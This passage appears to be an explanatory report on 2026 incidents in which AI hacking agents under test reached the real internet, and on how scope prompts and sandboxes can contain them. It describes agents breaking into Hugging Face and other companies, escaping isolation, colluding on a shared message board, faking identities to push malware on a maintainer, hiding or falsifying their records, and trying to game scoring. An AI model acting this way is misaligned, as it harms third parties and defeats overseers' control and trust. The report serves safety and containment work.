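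Anthropic has since tested newer models on a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this test, so it is hard to say how worrying the 30% is.

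### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and capture a flag. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified vulnerability didn't allow the attack.

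OpenAI had not intended the agents to have open internet access either. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, report that some agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

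Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public repositories. They went from a single server to administrative control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never took effect.

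OpenAI reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. They took over an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

OpenAI's first account said that the models were after the test solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They didn't use this method because they thought the scoring program would also check whether they had captured the flag through the intended vulnerability. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell,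 OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to beat. If so, the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anybody.

Wijk and colleagues probably provide better evidence of the agents' motives, since they examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material, and worked under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information. Some of the agents being studied had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

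The research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller but not trivial role. One of its agents ran code on a production server after reproducing an attack that the research model had developed, and others read small amounts of private data. When an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get wider access from that server, Hugging Face's controls blocked the attempt.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July anyway. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own test and stopped ExploitGym. Five days later it halted all use of the research model.

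### The AI Security Institute's test on the open internet

AISI's exercise of 122 runs took place in late July and compared a new cyber range with an existing one (AISI, *Incident Report*). The agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag (OpenAI, 2026). AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. The prompt identified the networks that were in scope and some systems that were not, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet.

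Agents took 19 actions outside the range, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). A gap this large between the two rates would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.02), but they were not. One agent left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found these and took up the offer. A single Mythos 5 agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

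In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent as telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." When challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

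GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less alarming. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the range. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI adds that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, and that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. AISI ended all the runs on 28 July, within an hour of a security alert.

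A misconfigured prompt partly explains why agents reached outside organisations. In a number of runs, it led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the Mythos 5 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe, and describes serious overreach and dishonesty. In its four earlier incidents, Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions or to coordinate with other agents, but Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test.

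### Other developers' models in Irregular's tests

Irregular also runs tests for other developers, and its configuration mistake affected their models too. On 29 July it told OpenAI about one such case. The OpenAI model's task was to find hidden information in a simulated environment without internet access. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website through what seems to have been a basic weakness. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data and paused the tests.

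Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases in less detail, and some of what is known about them comes from press reports. The main sources are a Reuters story, CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Developer | What the developer or Irregular confirmed | What rests on press reports |
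|---|---|---|
| Meta | Irregular's mistake gave a model unintended internet access during an evaluation, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service | The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it altered the affected company's internal systems (*The Information*, citing unnamed sources) |
| Google | Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular operated; Google has contacted those affected | The exercise was a capture-the-flag task whose fictional company shared its name with a real one (*The Wall Street Journal*) |

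Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved exactly the same problem as Anthropic's, and told Sabin much the same about Google's. It also said that Meta's case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

Sabin reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies it had reached as real. If so, this compares well with Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's experience with its research model is a reason for caution. A model that stops once might not stop again in the same situation, and the best way to find out is to re-run it from that point.

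"Mistake" may not fully describe what went wrong, because the open internet connection may have been partly a failure of communication. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. Such tests often allow internet access, so each side may have expected something different. Anthropic also wrote in July of a misunderstanding with its partner.

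### Disclosures since mid-September

OpenAI has continued to report unexpected behaviour, most of it much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. On 16 September, it disclosed six more cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They arose during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the misconduct included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

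Nine days later, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the Commission's credentials, reached non-public information or changed anything there. Most of the activity it had reviewed by then came from routine research tasks rather than hacking tests.

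Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no impact on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen.

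### Three ways an agent came to be online

| Cause | Cases | Did getting online take skill? | What happened outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access left open by mistake | Anthropic's four incidents; OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models in Irregular's tests | No | Agents broke into real systems, in the best-documented cases mostly through basic weaknesses |
| Access granted on purpose | AISI's test with seven models | No | Agents tried to deceive real people and plant malicious code; the most serious attempts failed |
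| Isolation defeated | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Yes | Hundreds of agents broke into a company's production systems |

The table sorts the cases by how the agents got online, which doesn't explain why they attacked once they were there. A misconfigured network gave Mythos 5 access to PyPI, but the model itself chose to publish malicious code. It did something comparable in AISI's test, where the access was deliberate.

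Several of the cases, across the three causes, involved agents that were stuck on their tasks. Opus 4.7 and the research model looked for real targets after failing to reach their fictional ones. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and some of AISI's believed that theirs were impossible. An agent that can solve its task as intended has less reason to go elsewhere. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured task with no solution inside its scope.

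### What the cases show about ability

The attack on Hugging Face is the only one of these cases in which agents had to break out of an isolated environment to get online, so it is the only one that shows they can. The other cases don't show whether Claude, Gemini or Meta's model could escape from a properly sealed environment, because the agents had no need to try.

A break-in outside the test is more impressive if the system was well defended. Anthropic says that in the incidents it disclosed in July, Claude found and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. These intrusions are good evidence that some real organisations are easy to break into, but they don't show much about how a model would do against a well-defended one.

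The agents could also often choose their victims. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company until that company's scanner installed the package. The cases are therefore relevant to criminals who will take any victim, but much less so to an attacker who needs to get into one particular bank.

Like the attack on Hugging Face, the other incidents don't give a success rate. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That is a poor estimate of how often Claude can break into a company, because in most of those runs it probably never tried. The right denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent attacked an outside system, which Anthropic has not published. AISI has a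 clear total of 122 runs, but its figure of ten measures how often agents went out of scope, not how often they could break in.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, sharing tools and stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones in its wider project that its members could not have reached alone. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. The attack therefore shows what a large group can do, which ordinary range tests don't measure. Comparing it directly with a result such as GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy would wrongly treat both as results for a single agent.

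Developers also can't be fairly compared by the number of incidents they have reported, because that number depends on how many tests each company ran, how many of those tests were connected to the internet, and how thoroughly the company searched for incidents afterwards. Anthropic's count rose from three to four after it found records that its first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity.

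Failed attempts are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 failed to get its code into the open-source project only because a person examined the code and refused it. A less careful maintainer might have approved it, and the same behaviour would then have counted as a successful attack.

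## Telling the agent what it may and may not touch

In the 2026 incidents, the prompts that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave their agents did not fully specify the scope of the test, meaning the targets, actions and networks it permits.

The targets are the systems the agent may attack. The permitted actions are what it may do while attacking them, such as deleting data or deceiving an employee. The network limits cover every other connection, including harmless ones, such as one used to download a tool. The scope defines what the agent has permission to touch, which is often far less than what it can reach.

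### What human testers agree in writing

Before they start, penetration testers agree on the scope with their client in a document called the rules of engagement. They usually list the addresses to test and the ones to avoid, decide whether the testers may trick staff or risk disrupting a service, and name someone to call if anything unexpected happens.

The document also records the owner's consent, without which the same work would be a crime. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access to the material and no consent from someone who does, and the person must know that the access is unauthorised to commit an offence. Neither law requires damage for these basic offences.

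Both laws concern what people do and intend, so they are hard to apply when an agent oversteps in a test and its operators didn't mean it to. But under both, only someone with control over a company's systems can consent to a test of them, so a developer can't bring the company into scope by naming it in a prompt.

A professional who finds a gap in the rules can call the client, and knows without being told that strangers are off limits. An agent working alone for 30 hours can rely only on its prompt and training. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, meant to make them behave as intended, needed to be told not to deceive people.

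### What the prompts left out

Anthropic has described its own prompts, and OpenAI has described the one that AISI used.

| Part of the scope | Typical rules for human testers | Anthropic's prompts | AISI's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | A list of addresses, with exclusions | A fictional scenario and a target machine, but nothing about which systems were in scope | The range's networks in scope; several named systems out of scope |
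| Permitted actions | Whether testers may deceive staff, change data or disrupt services | No prescribed method and no limits on where to look for the flag | No rule against deceiving people |
| Network limits | Which connections and outside services testers may use | A false statement that Claude had no internet access | Internet access, with no rules for using it |

AISI's list was much better than none, but it didn't make clear whether the agents were allowed to touch everything it left out. According to OpenAI, AISI intended the agents to interact with nothing outside the range.

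AISI published the prompt, and the security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from it that the models had found loopholes but broken no rules. That is a fair reading of the text, but a human expert would assume that a list of permitted targets excludes everyone else, and wouldn't need a separate rule against inventing identities to pressure a stranger. The Mythos 5 agent also edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it, which is hard to explain as an innocent misreading.

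The disagreement matters for scoring as well as for blame. To record whether an agent kept to the rules, testers need to write them down before the run. The simplest fix is to treat anything the prompt doesn't name as out of scope.

### Why a false claim does more damage than a broken instruction

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out what the company now expects of organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Testers should phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

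The two sentences have much the same effect as long as the network is sealed. If someone has misconfigured it and the agent finds an open connection, the instruction still applies. An agent given the claim instead has no rule about the internet, only a statement that conflicts with what it can see. It can conclude that the testers made a mistake or that the thing it has reached isn't really the internet, and only the second conclusion lets it carry on with the task.

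According to Anthropic's July account, Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The research model concluded that it had found a replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed the roughly 50,000 tokens in which the model had considered the question, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

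Testers can detect a broken instruction by checking the logs for forbidden connections. A false claim is harder to detect because there is no violation to look for, and the testers are likely to believe the claim themselves, as Anthropic and its partner did.

Still, the false claim can't explain all four incidents. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, though both had been told they were offline. Anthropic's main experiments also edited runs already under way. A direct test of the new rule would change only that sentence and repeat the task from the beginning.

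Agents can also find reasons not to follow instructions. In later tests, Anthropic found models redefining explicit prohibitions, for instance by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry isn't "attacking" the registry. A rule that names the action ("do not publish anything") leaves less room for this than one that relies on a word like "attack".

### A fictional target with a real namesake

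Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. Names are therefore poor boundaries, and even a vague resemblance can mislead an agent. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post on the AISI test, reports that Mythos 5 found a GitHub repository whose name contained a keyword from the exercise. The repository led it to another developer, whose email address shared a term with the range's records. It concluded that both developers were part of the exercise.

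iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent apparently thought GitHub itself was more likely to be "genuinely real" than a simulation. So an agent can believe that a system is real and still consider it a legitimate target.

Test builders can avoid exact matches with real web addresses by using ones that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. They can also list targets by numerical address. Neither precaution would have stopped the chain of coincidences on GitHub, so the prompt should also state that the agent may not touch a system just because it resembles the target.

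Anthropic examined how much permission affected what Opus 4.7 did by resampling its run with different additions. "Going further" in the table means changing data, trying to bypass a login or scanning the site.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
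| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which is what one would expect of a model that already knew. Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made a large one. (The percentages would fit 48 re-runs of each version. In that case, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.)

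The model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, and in one example it explained that taking part in the exercise was the authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted permission and whether this covered a real company's live system, it said every time that it had no such permission. Before an agent touches any system that the prompt doesn't list, testers could require it to answer this more specific question, because asking only whether it is authorised too easily gets a bad answer.

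### A task with no permitted solution

If no permitted route leads to the flag, an agent must either give up on the flag or go out of scope. Hacking tests push it towards capturing the flag because, as Anthropic points out, they reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, AISI's prompt also urged the agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

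Setting the scope therefore includes checking that the task is solvable, because one wrong entry can rule out the only route. Chaos Labs reports that in several AISI runs, a configuration error marked the intended way into the range as out of scope. Nothing was wrong with the range itself, so to catch such an error, someone has to complete the task under the exact prompt that the agents will get, and repeat this whenever the prompt changes. The builders of RangeBench used an agent for a similar check. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route.

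Checking the target before a run doesn't catch every problem. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the run, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. On a range like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route, nobody could have confirmed in advance that one existed.

In such cases the agent needs a permitted way to stop. Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times.

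Anthropic later tested the research model with changed instructions that let it end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment had failed. When the test started from the point where the model discovered its target was down, before it had begun looking for other targets, it quit within four turns every time. When the test started from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

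Testers have a reason to hesitate before letting an agent exit a task, because it might quit a hard task it could have solved, and its score would then understate its ability. The worry has some basis. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning and flagged only a few per cent of all episodes, but 18.6% of those flagged involved a made-up excuse to give up. Testers can reduce this problem by asking the agent to justify an exit, as Anthropic did, and by counting exits separately from failures.

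Anthropic had faced the same trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It built some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but left them out of the final version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake, and doubts that those tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness.

### Simulated tasks that only a forbidden route can solve

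Anthropic built several simulations to measure how models behave when they can't succeed within the rules. In one, a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in roughly 80% of runs. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The model couldn't finish a second set of tasks, drawn from ordinary programming work, without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

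| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on the capture-the-flag task, but no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 looks like an exception on that task, and the results don't show steady improvement across generations. The sandbox results look more like a trend.

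A third scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. The model couldn't complete the task honestly, and Anthropic told it that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability wouldn't count. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. So an impossible task doesn't by itself make a model go out of scope, and the model's training seems to matter a good deal.

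Anthropic is unsure how far these figures generalise. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. The order of the models may depend on how Anthropic built the auditor. The company also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in ordinary use.

The models may also have recognised that they were in a simulation, for example from messages that read as machine-written, which would make their behaviour less worrying. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. But Mythos 5 had wrongly drawn the same conclusion on the real internet.

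### Whether clearer scope would have prevented the incidents

In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained what was in and out of scope. Later experiments support this for Opus 4.7, which stopped in every re-run when a note denied it permission. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 had lost their targets, so a working way to end the task might have helped them more than a clearer list of what was in scope.

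The evidence for Mythos 5 is less reassuring. Anthropic returned to points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 55% of the time after one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

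These figures don't directly measure what a rule in the opening prompt would have done. The reminders arrived when the model was already pursuing its plan, and a rule at the start might have kept it from forming one. But Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in that run, so an opening rule would have been much further back than three turns by the time it mattered. The harness could repeat the scope after every action, which the experiment suggests would help.

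Other agents overstepped limits they had been given or had understood, including some of AISI's in solvable runs and some of OpenAI's in the attack on Hugging Face. No agent left the permitted network in the university test, which is more encouraging, but that test used 2025 models and had a person watching each one.

Written scope seems to work best on an agent that has misunderstood what it may do, and less well on one that has a plan and is looking for reasons to continue. The software developer Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. Even right after a reminder, Mythos 5 carried on in one re-run out of ten, and a single further action can publish a malicious package.

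## Isolating the test from the internet

Isolation restricts the network so that an agent that ignores or misreads its written scope still can't reach other people's systems. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance for organisations that test AI hacking ability, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI also concluded from its own incident that containment should hold whether or not the model tests it.

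A sandbox can protect both the tester's other systems and everyone else's from an agent. In the incidents that Anthropic and AISI reported, only the testers had this protection, because the agents could reach the whole internet. AISI's virtual machines isolated the agents from the rest of its infrastructure, and no agent tried to break out. Anthropic says its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Willison was most surprised that AISI ran its agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all".

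Ordinary security work has the same bias. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that most systems protect an organisation from attackers, and that few tools protect third parties from a capable AI attacker inside the organisation.

### Three network arrangements

| Arrangement | Realism gained | Risk accepted | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | The agent can attack everything the testers built, but only with the tools and information they supplied | A mistake in the set-up can go unnoticed, because everyone assumes the network is closed | Irregular's tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI understood them |
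| A limited service for installing software | The agent can also choose and install its own tools | The isolation depends on one more system working as intended | OpenAI's ExploitGym test |
| Open internet access | The agent has roughly what a human attacker has | Anyone online may become a target, and only the agent's instructions and training hold it back | AISI's 122 runs |

Even a closed network usually needs one outside connection, because the model runs on the developer's servers and not in the sandbox.

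How much realism a test loses on a closed network depends on the target. On a range like The Last Ones, the whole attack takes place on machines the testers built, so the agent mainly loses the ability to download tools and look things up. Testers can supply many tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones a strong model will need, and a wrong guess can look like a lack of ability. They can't close off a live system in the same way. For a test like the one on the university's network, the nearest equivalent is a connection that reaches only the addresses the owner has permitted.

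In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI gave agents no direct internet access but let them install software packages through a service it hosted internally. OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated, yet the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, so testers can't treat a limited connection as no connection.

### The argument for open access

AISI wants to measure what models can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, including internet access. Without it, an agent might fail because it lacks a tool or manual that any criminal could download. The score would then understate the model's abilities, and a developer relying on it might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular similarly argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because an unrealistic scenario does less to reduce the risk of misuse after release.

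This is a good reason to give agents what they would get from the internet, but they don't necessarily need the internet itself. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, which a limited service also allows. A human attacker would also use the internet for things like studying the target's staff and suppliers, but a fictional company has no real ones. An agent that searches for them will find nothing, or will find a stranger who happens to resemble the target, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub.

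Open internet access can also inflate a score, since agents sometimes search for published solutions. AISI's 122 runs compared two ranges rather than two network arrangements, so they don't show how much internet access affected the scores.

The argument is stronger for attacks that depend on people or services outside the target's network, such as deceiving an employee by email. But testers would have to simulate these people and services anyway, because nobody outside the test has agreed to take part.

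Simulating more of the internet also has a drawback. If models often encounter convincing replicas in training and testing, they are more likely to mistake the real internet for a full replica, as the research model did in Anthropic's third incident.

### Why AISI did not reconsider sooner

AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models. It now admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

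This could easily happen as models improve. A model that can barely finish beginner-level tasks is unlikely to do much damage online, but the range and its network settings can stay the same for more capable models, with no obvious occasion to reconsider them. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had asked to hack were the ones with the least restricted network access. Realism and containment probably both matter most in those tests.

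Internet access used to be the default for AISI's cyber ranges, but under its new rule staff must justify it each time. AISI also set out to build finer network controls into the ranges, so that agents keep only the connections a test needs. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the meantime. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made the promised changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations.

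The rule will help only if staff have to justify access for the model as well as the range. If they approve access for a range once and reuse the approval, the same problem will recur with the next generation of models.

### Anthropic's rules for itself and its partners

Anthropic also applies its August rules for outside testers to its own evaluations. By default, every cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox can connect only to the model's own API, the interface software uses to send text to the model and receive its replies. The API keys, the credentials for using that interface, stay outside the sandbox so that the agent never holds them. Someone must verify the whole configuration before every evaluation.

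The verification rule most directly addresses what went wrong in July. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants several, including verification, explicit limits in the prompt and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

A second layer helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Suppose testers misconfigure the network in one evaluation out of 100, and a check misses one in 20 of those errors. An agent would then have an unintended connection in one evaluation out of 2,000. But the check adds very little if the checker shares the builder's mistaken idea of how the network should be set up.

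Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet. When an outside evaluator wants internet access for a pre-release model, it and Anthropic work out whether they can reliably detect and stop runs in which the model leaves its scope. AISI's rule concerns whether the test needs the connection at all. A careful tester would check both, since a test can need internet access and still have no adequate way to stop the agent.

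### How the other rules compare

OpenAI first responded to the attack on Hugging Face by imposing strict infrastructure controls that slowed its research. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes a longer-term approach that covers training as well as evaluation.

The most detailed official rules are American. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly produced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST's contribution came from its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of CAISI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

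| Source of the rules | Usual arrangement | Further access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet; a connection only to the model's API | Case by case, if the testers can reliably stop a run that leaves its scope |
| AISI | Fine-grained network controls on its ranges | Staff must justify internet access |
| OpenAI | Offline environments with several layers of isolation | In August, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses partners' requests for internet access |
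| NIST, NSA and CISA | The least access the task requires, with a strict allowlist where possible | Any necessary connection goes through a monitored gateway |

An allowlist limits network traffic to the destinations listed on it. A well-written scope in the prompt tells the agent to stay within the same kind of limit, so testers can draw up both from the same list of targets.

AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend tailoring the sandbox to each evaluation's design, whereas Anthropic starts from one fixed arrangement. Tailoring makes sense for an institute that runs many kinds of test, and it avoids giving up realism unnecessarily. A fixed default is easier to verify because the checker always knows the right configuration. With a tailored sandbox, someone has to write down the intended connections for each test before anyone can check them.

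Closing the internet connection doesn't stop agents from getting information from one another. OpenAI's agents shared a message board although they were supposed to be separate, and some of AISI's agents found what earlier agents had left behind. The American practices address this by advising testers to use infrastructure only once where possible and to restrict communication between agents to the intended channels. The three agencies also tell testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Australian guidance adds that agents should get limited permissions and short-lived credentials that testers can revoke quickly.

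Running the tests on a network confirmed to be closed would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, since Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake and AISI had chosen to allow it. This would not have been enough for OpenAI's ExploitGym test, where agents escaped a network that was already restricted. Irregular expects better use of existing safeguards to prevent most incidents like its own for now, but warns that this may change as models get stronger.

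The American practices are voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that the institute does not want to mandate requirements, though it hopes shared practice could later inform formal standards. Anthropic's partners probably have more reason to follow its rules, because Anthropic decides who may test its unreleased models.

### When a partner builds the environment

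In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt contradicted the network that Irregular had built, and anyone could have found this by comparing the two. According to btw.media, a news site, a misunderstanding between the companies left the connection open.

EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error that left the tests without their isolation controls. He said Irregular fixed it the same day.

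The two explanations call for different remedies. If both companies wanted a closed network and someone set it up wrongly, a check before the run should have caught the error. If one company expected internet access and the other didn't, the network could have passed the check, depending on who did it. Irregular's account supports both explanations to some extent. The company says the internet access was unintentional, but it also plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions and agree them with its customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings". The companies need to agree on the set-up before anyone checks it, because the checker has to know what the network is supposed to look like.

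Verification also has to fit a tight schedule. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on several models in about 48 to 72 hours. It often changes the settings between experiments, and each change could make the network differ from what the prompt describes.

Even rare failures become likely over enough runs. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The incidents usually occurred hundreds of turns into a run, so a short trial probably would not have revealed the problem.

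Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't match a real company or website, but in this case it missed the real domain because the site was not widely known. Someone can also register a matching domain after the check. Irregular now wants to review names continuously and revalidate its evaluations before each run.

Sharing an evaluation partner can expose several developers to the same mistake. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's production database. Nobody seems to have recognised the fault until Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of that review, but didn't notify Irregular until 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's case on 29 July. Telling the partner on the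 first day would be an easy precaution when other developers may be using the same environment.

Anthropic had been stricter with its own network. As part of a security-hardening effort that began in April, it blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It acknowledges that its work on containing and monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

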